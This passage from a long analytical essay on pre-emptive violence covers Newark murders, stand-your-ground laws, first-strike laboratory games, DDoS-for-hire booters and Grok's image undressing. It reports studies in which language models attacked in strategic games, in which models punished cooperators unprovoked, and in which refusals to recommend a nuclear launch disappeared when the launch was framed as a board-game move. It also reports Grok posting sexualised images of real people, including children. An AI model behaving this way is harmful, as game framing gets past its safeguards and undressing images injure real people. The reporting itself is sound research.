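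To see how much these changes could explain, O'Flaherty and Sethi applied other researchers' estimates of how arrests, prisons and police numbers affect murder. The estimates predict between about 67 and 89 murders in 2006, but there were 105. That leaves 16 to 38 murders to be explained by pre-emption or something else, and a gap of 16 could be chance. They argue that most of the estimates come from peaceable kingdoms and would understate the effect in a place like Newark. That is plausible, but it assumes that Newark was a war zone in their sense, which is the point in dispute.

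Trends in other crimes give some indirect support to their account. Reported robberies and aggravated assaults fell by about 30 per cent and burglaries by 28 per cent, so a general crime wave had not overwhelmed the police. The chance of arrest for robbery had hardly changed, so robbers had no new encouragement. But arrests per aggravated assault fell by about a quarter, and assaults still became less common. If weaker policing had simply emboldened violent people, assaults should have risen too.

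Police records of motive do not establish whether fear caused the extra murders. The police attributed 3 murders to disputes in 2000 and 36 in 2006, but the number with no known motive fell from 27 to 11 over the same period, so part of the increase may come from better record-keeping. The dispute category also includes revenge killings and does not separate killers who were afraid from those who were angry. O'Flaherty and Sethi concede that they have "no direct empirical evidence" of the extra murders that fear is supposed to have caused.

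In *Comment on "Peaceable Kingdoms and War Zones"*, printed with the study, Cruces (2010) objected that the study treats killers as isolated individuals and neglects organised crime. Gang leaders can order killings, but they can also suppress violence that is bad for business. Early in 2008 Newark went more than forty days without a murder, its longest recorded spell. O'Flaherty and Sethi thought fear might be collapsing as suddenly as it had spread, while Cruces suggested that rival gangs might have agreed a truce. However, the police attributed fewer murders to gangs in 2006 than in 2000, so a simple gang war is unlikely to have caused the rise in murders.

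If fear was driving the murders, the city had to be careful about what it told people. O'Flaherty and Sethi warned that people who saw billboards reading "Stop the killing" would learn that a lot of killing was going on. They preferred publicity about solved cases, provided it was true, and about how badly most Newark shooters aimed. They also suggested later closing times for bars that banned guns and had few shootings. People who would kill only out of fear could then spend their evenings away from the people they had reason to fear.

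### Laws that make it safer to shoot

Between 2000 and 2010, more than twenty American states reduced the legal risk of killing in self-defence. English common law, the source of most American self-defence law, required people under attack to retreat if they safely could before using deadly force, except in their own homes. "Stand your ground" laws remove that duty in public places. Florida passed the first of the recent wave in 2005, and RAND counts at least 35 states that now have such a law or something close to it (Stateline, *Stand-your-ground laws linked to higher homicide rates, new report finds*, 2025).

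States passed these laws at different times, so researchers can compare the change in homicide in states that had just adopted one with the change elsewhere. Cheng and Hoekstra (2013) made this comparison for 21 adopting states in *Does Strengthening Self-Defense Law Deter Crime or Escalate Violence?* They found that the laws increased homicides by about 8 per cent, or 600 a year, and did not reduce burglary, robbery or aggravated assault. Car theft and larceny, which the laws should not affect, showed no clear change. The increase in homicides was larger in states that had previously required people to retreat (12 per cent) than in the others (5 per cent). One would expect this if the laws caused the increase, but the difference could be due to chance. The estimates are also much less precise when small states count as much as large ones.

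Later studies mostly agree. *Analysis of “Stand Your Ground” Self-defense Laws and Statewide Rates of Homicides* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) used death records from 41 states for 1999 to 2017 and found increases of 7.8 per cent in homicides and 8.0 per cent in gun homicides, with no change in suicides. Homicides or gun homicides rose by 16 to 34 per cent in Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana and Missouri, but did not change significantly in Texas, Arizona and several other states. A 2017 study by Chandler McClellan and Erdal Tekin found about 30 more homicides a month, according to Vital City's *Stand Your Ground Laws and Women’s Safety*. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates a 6 per cent increase in gun homicides after five or more years, with an 80 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0 and 13 per cent. The main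 exception is *No Retreat*, which covers 1980 to 2018 and finds no strong relationship with crime in either direction.

RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) gave its highest rating, "supportive", to the evidence that these laws increase gun homicides. In January, RAND (2026) published the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review of this research, drawing on 207 studies. According to the website We Are The Mighty, RAND now links the laws to higher rates of total homicides as well as gun homicides.

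In the threshold model, a lower legal risk reduces the burden of striking, so frightened people should strike on weaker suspicion. The model therefore predicts a rise in homicide, but homicide could also rise for other reasons. Some of the additional killings may have been lawful defence against an attack already under way. Cheng and Hoekstra found about three more killings per state each year that police classified as justified, from a base of five. By one older estimate, police record only a fifth of justified killings as justified. If so, about 270 of the 600 additional homicides could have been lawful. Cheng and Hoekstra think it unlikely, though not impossible, that all the additional homicides were lawful.

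Criminals may also have become more violent because they expected their victims to shoot. Murders committed during other felonies rose by about 20 per cent in most of Cheng and Hoekstra's calculations, but the effect disappeared when they allowed each state its own trend. A robber who shoots a shopkeeper because he expects the shopkeeper to shoot is striking pre-emptively, even though he came only to steal. Other killers may have been angry and hoped that a jury would accept a plea of self-defence. Homicide totals include all these killings and are not broken down by motive.

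The laws also cover only killers who reasonably feared imminent death or serious injury, so they might protect Schelling's householder on the stairs but not someone who ambushes an enemy he expects to attack next week. Vital City argues that this requirement fails women who defend themselves against abusive partners, because their fear comes from years of threats and violence rather than a single confrontation. It cites an analysis of 237 Florida cases in which courts convicted about 40 per cent of the men who invoked the law, but about 80 per cent of women in comparable circumstances.

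### What a bullet does that an accusation does not

The Newark model assumes that killing someone stops them from shooting back. If it didn't, having a gun would not change a person's own risk. Nobody would then shoot out of fear, and in O'Flaherty and Sethi's example only the 15 per cent of people who gain from killing would shoot. Lowering the average k from 1.03 to 1.02 would raise that share by about a quarter of a percentage point.

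The model exaggerates the advantage of shooting first, because each dispute in it ends after at most one death. In a real feud, the dead man's friends may come after the killer, as families did in the Greek civil war. Someone who is accused, unlike someone who is killed, can usually respond himself, unless the accusation gets him jailed or destroys his credibility.

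## Laboratory games in which either player can strike first

Newark's police records could not show whether killers were afraid or angry. Experimenters can better distinguish fear from anger with a game in which attacking never earns money. If people attack more often when their opponent can attack them than when the opponent cannot, the difference is a measure of fear.

### The button game

In 2013 the psychologists Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi published an experiment they called the preemptive strike game. Two strangers sit at separate computers with 1,500 yen each, and for 60 seconds either can press a button. If neither does, both keep their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press. A player who presses ends up with at most 1,400 yen, so a player gains by pressing only if the other was going to press.

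In a follow-up study, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017), the same three psychologists found that half of the 32 people who played this version pressed the button. In another version, only one of the two players could press the button, so that player had nothing to fear, and one person in 26 pressed it.

A player who thinks she is as fast as her opponent loses less on average by pressing than by waiting if the chance that he will press, *p*, is above 0.18. If she waits, she loses 1,000*p* yen on average. If she presses, she loses 100 yen when he does nothing. When he presses too, she has an even chance of losing 100 or 1,000 yen, which averages 550.

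In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis about the experiment, Simunovic writes that players had "no reasonable expectation of the other party wanting to" press the button. Half of them pressed it, though perhaps few wanted to. Against such opponents, waiting cost 500 yen on average and pressing cost 325, so players who pressed out of fear made the better choice. If everyone had expected peace, waiting would have been better, which makes this an assurance game.

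In the 2017 study, 176 students at Hokkaido University played for lower stakes. Each received 1,000 yen, about nine dollars, and an attack cost the victim 500 yen instead of 1,000. Only 34 students, or 19 per cent, pressed the button. With these payoffs, pressing is worthwhile on average only if *p* is above 0.33, so this time the students who pressed would have done better on average by waiting. Mifune and colleagues suspect that the smaller loss made people less afraid, as the threshold model would predict. But they were comparing separate experiments, and the rate varies even with the same payoffs. In a second study from 2013, with the original payoffs and 132 players, the rate was 30 per cent.

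The 2017 study had no version with a harmless opponent, so its evidence about motives comes from a questionnaire. On a seven-point scale, students who had pressed rated their worry that the other player would press first at 5.5 on average, compared with 3.7 for the rest. Of the 34 who had pressed, 17 said they would be happier with peace than with a successful attack, 12 said they would be equally satisfied with either, and five said they would be happier with a successful attack.

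These answers are weaker evidence than the comparison with a harmless opponent, because people who have just taken money from a stranger have a reason to say they were afraid. The twelve who were indifferent had no strong preference for peace, so a little fear may have been enough to make them attack. The comparison is also limited, because only 26 people played the safe version. The true rate of unprovoked attack could therefore be as high as 20 per cent, about the same as the overall attack rate in 2017.

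In 2017, 30 per cent of men pressed the button, compared with 5 per cent of women, although the 2013 studies had found no clear difference. Mifune and colleagues suggest overconfidence as one explanation. In the earlier experiments, almost everyone who pressed did so within the first second, so the game was a race. If a player is sure of winning, the threshold in the 2017 version drops from 0.33 to 0.20.

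### Groups and nationalities

Before playing, the students in the 2017 study chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, and the experimenters told them whether their opponent shared their taste. The attack rate was 19.3 per cent either way, so a group label with no history behind it did not make people more afraid.

Real nationalities can matter more. In *War or Peace?*, positive media accounts of economic ties between the United States and China made Americans less likely to strike Chinese players, and negative accounts made them more likely to strike them. Neither change extended to Japanese players. The paper concludes that strikes were mainly defensive, based partly on participants saying they would be unlikely to attack someone who could not attack them. But they were answering a hypothetical question, and the negative accounts also made people angrier about China's rise, so fear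 may not have been the only cause.

*Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) found that the attack rate was highest when a group of three faced one person. The researchers had predicted that people would strike most often when they faced a group, because earlier studies had found that groups frighten people.

In *What Makes People Go to War?*, Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2015) tested whether people attack another group for aggressive or defensive reasons. They found that the wish to protect one's own group led people both to retaliate and to attack pre-emptively. When the other group posed no threat, the result was "full peace". This agrees with the button game, where people almost never attacked a harmless opponent.

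### When a strike can destroy both players

*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) studied a much more damaging attack than the one in the button game, where people lose a few dollars. Two players earn money over many rounds, and in any round one can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns very little from then on and can never strike back. The attacker gains nothing except safety. Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and up to 80 per cent of players struck. There was much less hostility where players trusted each other.

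Players in that game could not retaliate after a strike. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) added retaliation by letting 228 students in Melbourne buy weapons, called rockets. In each of 12 rounds, a player could buy one rocket for A$1, and a strike cost A$1.50. A strike by either player ruined only the one with fewer rockets, or both if they had the same number. In a final round, players could strike but not buy rockets.

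In the basic version, with 29 pairs, each player could see how many rockets the other had. Nobody struck while the numbers were equal. In 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket every round, spending 12 dollars each, and neither struck. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead at some point, and 13 of these pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the numbers became unequal.

The player who got ahead was safe for the moment, since the weaker one could not strike successfully. But the leader could be in danger after falling behind later, and staying ahead meant buying more rockets. A strike cost 1.50 and ended that expense, so attacking could save some money. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge this motive, but it matters only to a player who expects the opponent to keep arming. When asked why they had bought rockets, 82 per cent of buyers in two of the four versions of the game said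 it was for security, and fewer than 5 per cent said it was to deactivate others. Fear cannot easily explain the attacks by three players in the basic version who waited until the last round to strike, when the opponent could no longer catch up.

In another version one player started half a rocket ahead, so the two could never be level. Strikes occurred in 21 of 30 pairs, and in nine of those the stronger player struck in the first round. People in the button game had left powerless opponents alone, but an opponent without a working button could never become dangerous, while one with fewer rockets could buy more. In four pairs the stronger player neither struck nor bought a rocket in the first round, and the weaker one overtook them and struck. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, too wide to close in one round. Schelling thought that being unable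 to surprise an enemy could help a person, but these results suggest that it helps only if the enemy expects the inability to last.

Hiding the number of rockets reduced strikes from 13 of 29 pairs to three. All three strikes ruined both players, and one striker said afterwards that it had been a mistake. In 16 pairs, one player was ahead at some point and could have struck safely, but none of these players knew it. Retaliation therefore did not have to be certain to deter people. This supports Kalyvas's view that villagers kept quiet when a victim's family might avenge him, although the villagers risked their lives, which is far more than the hour's earnings the students risked.

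### Paying to hurt someone harmless

If people often paid to hurt others who posed no threat, the strikes in these games would be poor evidence of fear. Psychologists have looked for such spite in a related game, in which people can help their own group with or without harming another. According to Mifune and colleagues, the great majority of players in most of these studies chose to help without harming. In a few studies, players did more harm when the victims could not retaliate or when the players were mentally overloaded.

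People are much more willing to pay to harm someone they resent. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) gave 40 pence each to a representative sample of 491 British adults, who could spend it on reducing the one-pound bonus another person had earned by counting small pictures in a grid. Each penny spent destroyed five pence of the bonus. Some of the targets had copied their answers from a large language model. The participants gained nothing from destroying a bonus and had nothing to fear from its owner, yet on average they destroyed 36 per cent of the bonus of people who had relied on the model for every task.

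The button game offered a better rate, 1,000 yen of damage for 100 yen, but almost nobody pressed the button against a harmless stranger. Price therefore does not explain the difference. Resentment might, because people seem to have punished what they saw as an undeserved reward, and some did so on suspicion alone. They destroyed more of a person's bonus when that person only claimed not to have used the model than when the experimenters had observed that they hadn't. The design may have encouraged destruction, because all 13 of the participants' decisions were about how much to destroy.

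How often people attack when they don't fear being attacked first depends on who the target is. Strangers with no history rarely do, but neighbours who have been quarrelling for years are closer to the people in the British experiment, and many of them would attack even without that fear.

| What the striker faced | Experiment | Who struck |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent who could not strike | Button game, 2013 | 1 of 26 people |
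| A possible loss of 500 yen | Button game, 2017 | 34 of 176 people |
| A possible loss of 1,000 yen | Button game, 2013 | 50% of 32 people, 30% of 132 |
| A possible loss of nearly everything | Abbink and de Haan | Up to 80% of people |
| Certain ruin for both after a strike | Rocket game, visible and equal | 0 of 29 pairs |
| Possible ruin for both after a strike | Rocket game, hidden | 3 of 29 pairs |
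| A weaker opponent who might catch up | Rocket game, visible and unequal | 13 of 17 pairs |

The share of pairs in which someone strikes is higher than the share of people who strike, because a pair counts if either player does. If 30 per cent of people strike, each deciding independently, there will be a strike in about half of pairs.

### Talk, repetition and anonymity

Trading made strikes less common in the rocket game. In a fourth version, one player again started half a rocket ahead, but each round the two could also divide seven dollars if they agreed how. They almost always agreed, usually on an even split, and the share of pairs in which a player struck fell from 70 per cent to 27 per cent. Trade gave both players something to lose and repeated evidence that the other was reasonable. The experiment cannot separate these two effects.

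In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied a declining power that can fight a rising one now or bargain with it later from a weaker position. Communication, repeated dealings between the same players, and a smaller shift in power each made war less likely.

The effect of anonymity is harder to assess. In the button game, the players never learned each other's names, and even the assistant who dealt with them could not tell what any of them had done, which removed the fear of revenge or disgrace after the experiment. But a player who lost money knew who had attacked, since there was only one other player. One version of the rocket game hid the weapons but not the attacker. These games therefore cannot show what happens when a victim has many possible enemies and cannot tell which of them struck, which is when traceability matters most.

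### Language models as players

Researchers have begun to use language models as players in these games. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had four models play 320 games. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Newer versions have since replaced all four. In each round, every player chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game.

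| Version | Games with an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players, told there are ten rounds | 100% |

Attacks in this game cannot be attributed to fear alone, because Chupilkin told the models that the best outcome was to attack a peaceful opponent and the worst was to be attacked while peaceful. They therefore had a reason to attack whatever they expected the opponent to do. Their written reasoning contains both fear of attack and the pursuit of gain. GPT-5 wrote in one game that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Chupilkin classed 28 per cent of the reasoning in the basic version as precautionary or pre-emptive, and 34 per cent in the three-player version. He cautions that such text records the considerations a model put forward and does not give direct access to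 a stable state of mind.

The three-player result is the most relevant to a society in which anyone might attack. By Chupilkin's counts, 62 per cent of players attacked when there were three, compared with 49 per cent in the basic version. These are rates for individual players, so they do not rise just because a game with more players is more likely to contain an attacker.

Messages had the opposite effect and roughly halved the share of players who attacked. One GPT-5 player proposed that anyone should give one round's notice before ending the peace, which would have removed the advantage of surprise. Another answered a peace offer by announcing an immediate attack. Games in which both players attacked fell from 27 to 7, while games with a single attacker rose from 25 to 27. Chupilkin infers that talk is especially good at preventing mutual first strikes. However, if every player becomes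 half as likely to attack, the chance that both attack falls by about three-quarters anyway, so we cannot tell from these counts which motive the messages weakened.

The models also differed greatly. Across all versions, 96 per cent of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, compared with 32.5 per cent of Sonnet's. Sonnet never attacked in the basic version but always attacked when it knew the number of rounds. The students in Melbourne also knew when their game would end, and 16 of the 29 pairs in the basic version stayed at peace throughout. But the students had no prize for attacking a peaceful opponent, so the contrast does not show that models are more aggressive than people.

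Other studies with models are less informative about fear. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only one side has nuclear weapons, retaliation is impossible and launching wins the game, so any launch is predatory. Several models in that study refused to answer when researchers asked them directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in a board game. Experiments that present an attack as a game may therefore bypass the reluctance a model would show towards a real request. One scenario in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) does concern fear, but its instructions state that the enemy may launch within hours and that hesitation means annihilation, so a launch would not show how much suspicion is enough to make a model strike first.

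There is also some evidence of unprovoked harm by models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had them play a game in which members of a group contribute to a common fund and can then pay to punish each other. People can punish the most generous contributors in retaliation, but some models did so in the first round, before anyone had punished them. This pattern changed with model size and the wording of the instructions, so it is probably not a stable tendency.

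An AI service would act for a person, so experiments on delegation come closer to the neighbours' situation. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed in advance. It suggests that the agent commits them to a plan they cannot change in anger. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three with different kinds of AI help. Groups earned significantly more only when members could hand the bargaining over to the AI, although just 19 per cent of people liked that option best. Neither set of experiments gave anyone a way to attack. An agent that follows instructions set in advance won't act in anger, but a frightened owner could instruct it to press the button in the first second.

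### What the players could not do

The stakes in all these games were small. *Vasopressin enhances human preemptive strike in both males and females* had some of the highest in a button game, giving each player 3,000 yen (about 27 dollars) and charging 700 yen for a strike. Small stakes could make strikes less common, since few people are very afraid of losing ten dollars and the 2017 results suggest that people strike less when they have less to lose. They could also make strikes more common, because few people feel very guilty about taking ten dollars from a stranger, especially when the experimenter provided the money and the instructions avoid words such as "attack".

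Most of the players were students in Japan or Australia. Mifune and colleagues point out that their students live in a rich, peaceful society with strong norms against aggression, and people who have lived through a feud or civil war may judge threats differently.

The limited choice of actions is a more serious problem. A player in the button game can press or wait, but cannot leave, warn the other player, call for help or pay to protect the money. Some who pressed might have bought protection instead, like Jervis's householder, who puts bars on the windows. A first press also disarms the opponent completely, so the advantage of striking first is as large as it can be.

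## Websites that sell attacks on anyone's internet connection

People can already pay to attack each other through *booters*, websites that flood an internet address with traffic until the connection stops working. This is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. The name "booter" comes from booting an opponent out of an online game. Booters have existed since at least 2005. They sell only one kind of attack, but they are the closest working precedent for a service that lets anyone attack anyone else.

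The customer opens an account, pays for a subscription, and types in the target's address. The booter's servers then carry out the attack, usually by getting badly configured machines elsewhere on the internet to flood the target with unwanted replies. The customer needs no technical skill, and the victim sees traffic only from those machines.

For *Exploring the provision of online booter services* (2016), Hutchings and Clayton tried in 2014 to survey the operators of all 63 booters they could find, and received 13 responses. Most of these operators said their services let people test their own networks, but they readily admitted that customers used them to attack others. One said of his customers, "It's not for me to decide whether they are attacking something illegally," which in practice meant complying with every request, regardless of the harm to third parties.

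### Seven cents an attack

Across the booters in Hutchings and Clayton's survey, the cheapest subscription cost a median of $4 and typically allowed ten-minute attacks on one target at a time. More recently, about $20 has bought a month of unlimited attacks, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025).

Customers used these subscriptions heavily. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) analysed leaked and published records from three booters, which listed 637,381 attacks on 184,919 addresses. One of the three, Asylum Stresser, earned $35,382 in 18 months from 3,963 subscribers and carried out 483,373 attacks. That is about 120 attacks per subscriber and about seven cents of revenue per attack. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy) reports that a larger booter, vDOS, earned over $597,000 from 915,000 attacks in two years, or about 65 cents per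 attack. For someone who already has an unlimited subscription, another attack is free and takes only as long as filling in a form.

### Who buys, and who gets hit

Most victims are ordinary internet users. In *Who Gets the Boot?* (2016), Noroozian, Korczynski and colleagues used decoy machines to record attacks and found that most hit the networks that connect homes and other end users. The number of victims at each broadband provider closely followed its number of subscribers. Karami and colleagues also found that the targets were mainly home connections and gaming servers, with a few government, police and journalists' websites.

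Six operators gave Hutchings and Clayton estimates of what their customers attacked. On average, they estimated that 40 per cent of attacks targeted individual users or organisations and 37 per cent targeted game servers. But their estimates for individuals and organisations ranged from 1 to 95 per cent.

Many of the customers are gamers trying to win. An earlier study that Hutchings and Clayton summarise examined a leaked database of 48,000 attacks over 52 days and concluded that most users were gamers. They could use an attack to knock out a strong opponent, cut off the other team's voice chat or disrupt the game. Vu and colleagues also describe teenagers who disrupt online exams at school. Collier, Thomas and colleagues found in *Booting the Booters* that attacks rose and fell with the school holidays.

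These attacks are mostly predatory. A player who disconnects a good opponent improves his chance of winning whether or not the opponent was about to attack him, and a pupil who stops an exam is not defending himself against anyone. But the evidence about motive is indirect, because the leaked logs record targets and not reasons, and Hutchings and Clayton questioned sellers, who may not know why people buy. None of the sellers they quote mentions a customer who attacked because he expected to be attacked.

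### Why the target can hit back

According to *DDoS-as-a-Service* (2017), many households get their telephone and television through their internet connection, so an attack can cut off all three. The victim can still retaliate by ordering an attack from a booter's website on a mobile phone, because the booter's servers carry it out. He can also wait for the attack to end. A typical attack lasts five to ten minutes, though customers can order several in a row. At vDOS, the average was about 28 minutes.

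In the threshold model, this means that M is close to L. Suppose that an attack does a person 100 units of harm if she waits and 95 if she has struck first, because her opponent then has to get his phone to attack her. If a strike costs her 45 units, striking first is not worthwhile even if she is certain to be attacked. If it costs her 1, striking first is worthwhile once she puts the chance of being attacked above 0.20. A very low price can therefore make striking first worthwhile even when it barely disarms the target.

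At that price, however, few people need fear to make them attack. Someone who would get just 2 units of satisfaction from knocking a peaceful opponent offline should do it even if she is certain he is harmless. Fear could sway only people who would enjoy the attack less than the trivial cost of ordering it. Under the model, a cheap weapon of this kind should therefore attract mostly predators, including many with only a slight wish to hurt anyone.

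Pre-emptive attacks are most plausible during a match. A player who is knocked offline with ten minutes left will probably lose, and retaliating later won't change the result. Two players who each suspect the other of having a booter might therefore race to attack first. But a player who wants to win has reason to attack even if he doesn't fear being attacked, and the logs would look the same whichever motive he had.

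Players who fear an attack can also protect themselves without attacking anyone. A booter needs the target's internet address, so a player who hides it is hard to attack. Some attackers apparently pay for these addresses. In 2014 Australian police charged a 21-year-old man who had allegedly broken into an online game's servers and received 880 payments for players' data, including their addresses. Hutchings and Clayton could not find out how the case ended.

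### Reprisals and protection for sale

The clearest evidence of retaliation is the attacks on people who tried to shut booters down. In April 2018 an operation led by Dutch police seized Webstresser, then the largest booter. Over the next four weeks, attacks on targets in the Netherlands were 146 per cent above the expected level, while attacks on the United States, France, Germany and Poland fell. Collier and colleagues attribute the increase to reprisals against the Dutch police. In September 2016 the journalist Brian Krebs wrote about the leaked vDOS database, and police arrested two alleged operators within hours. Soon afterwards, someone hit his website with an attack that was then reportedly the largest on record.

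The attackers in those cases knew whom to blame, but an ordinary victim often does not. The FBI's internet crime centre (IC3) warns in *Booter and Stresser Services Increase the Scale and Frequency* that booters can obscure who is behind an attack. A player who loses his connection just as he is about to win can make a good guess, but a teenager with several enemies may not know which of them to hit back. Retaliation among players is likely but poorly documented. The published totals do not show it, but someone could look for it by checking whether victims in the leaked databases later became customers, and whom they attacked.

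Booter operators attack each other. According to Krebs on Security, Brian Krebs's news site, until recently they worried less about the police than about harassment from customers and victims and "incessant attacks" from rival booters. Many use Cloudflare, a company that filters out attack traffic. Operators may attack rivals to take their customers as well as to retaliate, but the attacks are incessant, which suggests that a single attack rarely keeps a rival offline for long.

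If booters sold exemption from their own attacks, a frightened person could buy safety without hurting anyone, and the sellers would profit from keeping people afraid. Some people appear to have sold both attacks and protection. One of the operators Hutchings and Clayton surveyed was also involved in a business that protected customers from DDoS attacks, and in January 2015 Krebs on Security ran a report headlined "Spreading the Disease and Selling the Cure". Neither example shows that a booter ever sold a promise not to attack someone. Extortion is closer to that, since criminals have attacked businesses such as betting sites, often just before a big sporting event, and demanded money to stop.

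### What reduced the attacks

Buying an attack is illegal in most countries, but police have mostly pursued the sites' operators, because police believe that many customers are minors. Researchers have measured how the number of attacks changed after several interventions. The percentages below compare the number of attacks with the number expected without the intervention. The expected numbers come from Collier and colleagues for interventions up to 2018, and from Vu and colleagues for later ones.

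| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Warning advertisements in the UK, December 2017 to June 2018 | Growth stopped in the UK | 7 or 8 months |
| Seizure of Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
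| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, with three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 48 booters, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 11 booters, May 2023 | No clear change | |

Collier and colleagues looked for unusual falls in the number of attacks and then matched them to events, so some matches could be coincidences. Two falls followed sentencings, but other sentencings had no visible effect, and the Mirai case coincided with other disruptions. The researchers conclude that court cases have no consistent effect. In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues studied the December 2018 operation using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They too found only a temporary reduction, and saw one booter quickly return at a new address.

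The longest global effect came after HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its marketplace for booters, where they advertised and customers compared them. The booters could keep operating, but people had more trouble finding one that worked.

The British advertisements cost even less. The National Crime Agency (NCA) spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements to tell people in the UK who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on UK targets stopped growing, while the number on American targets kept rising. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements discouraged new customers, who had believed that booting was more or less legal and did little harm. Similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results, so the British success may not be easy to repeat.

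Making payment less convenient also put many people off. After PayPal closed booters' accounts, only 11 per cent of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to Collier and colleagues' summary of the research. Fewer than 2 per cent of registered users subscribed to Lizard Stresser, which accepted only Bitcoin, compared with 15 and 23 per cent at two booters that took PayPal. Lizard Stresser's publicity may have attracted people who were merely curious. Still, these figures suggest that many customers had only a weak reason to attack, since someone who seriously feared an enemy would probably have taken the trouble to get Bitcoin.

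The December 2022 operation closed 48 booters, about half of those then running. Of these, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. The replacement sites drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the originals, yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, perhaps because customers had moved to other booters. Even the temporary fall in attacks may have been partly seasonal, since attacks often drop around Christmas. Two of the four datasets that Vu and colleagues used show a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown. After the smaller operation in May 2023, all 11 booters returned.

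The NCA also ran fake booters and warned people who registered that they were breaking the law. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months. HackForums users became more worried about arrest than five years earlier, and fewer of them thought booting was legal. But people who visited the seized sites took few precautions. Only about 2 per cent of visits came through a public proxy, which hides the visitor's address.

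In December 2024 police seized 27 more booters and identified 300 users for further action. In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, which had already lost a web address in 2022. According to Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, the site had more than 550,000 users and charged from €25 to €19,999. Greig puts its attacks since 2022 in the hundreds, but Markovic (2026), in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services*, reports hundreds of thousands, which is far more plausible for a site with that many users. According to Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, the total number of DDoS attacks may now be falling, partly because of the police, but the attacks are becoming more intense.

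The quick recovery after takedowns is only weak evidence that customers were not acting out of fear. If they had been, fewer attacks should have left them less afraid and less inclined to attack once booters were available again. But fear could produce the same recovery if the fall in attacks was too small. In the earlier example of a hundred people, once everyone is striking, the share who strike has to drop below 16 per cent before peace can return. The growth in attacks before the takedowns is slightly better evidence. Between June 2016 and April 2019, the underlying trend in Collier and colleagues' model rose by a steady 1 per cent or so a week, without the sudden jump that spreading fear can cause. However, a panic within a single gaming community would be too small to show up in those worldwide totals.

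## Grok's image editing and AI agents that accuse people, 2025 to 2026

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, could let people do more lasting harm than a booter, which can only cut off someone's connection for a few minutes. From late December 2025, people on the social network X, which xAI owns, used Grok to undress strangers in photographs. A user replied to a photograph and told Grok what clothing to remove, and Grok posted the altered picture in the same public thread.

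This took much less work than earlier methods. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps that people used to take: finding a capable tool, getting a picture of the target, making the fake in private, and publishing it somewhere else. On X, the picture was often already posted, and a user could get Grok to make and publish the fake with a one-sentence request.

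### Millions of images in nine days

Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted over 4.4 million images in the nine days starting then, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). On 8 January X limited image-making by Grok's public account to paying subscribers, and the numbers fell sharply. The following week X said the account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. Neither change applied to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

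Four groups have measured how much of Grok's output was sexual. Conger and colleagues used AI models to sort the images and checked some by hand. They also report a separate estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group. The other two groups are AI Forensics, which published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), and Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology.

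| Who measured | Sample | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images, published 5 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations, 19 February to 27 March | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok carried out | 3% |

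The first two shares imply about 1.8 million and 3 million images. The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which implies about 23,000 in all.

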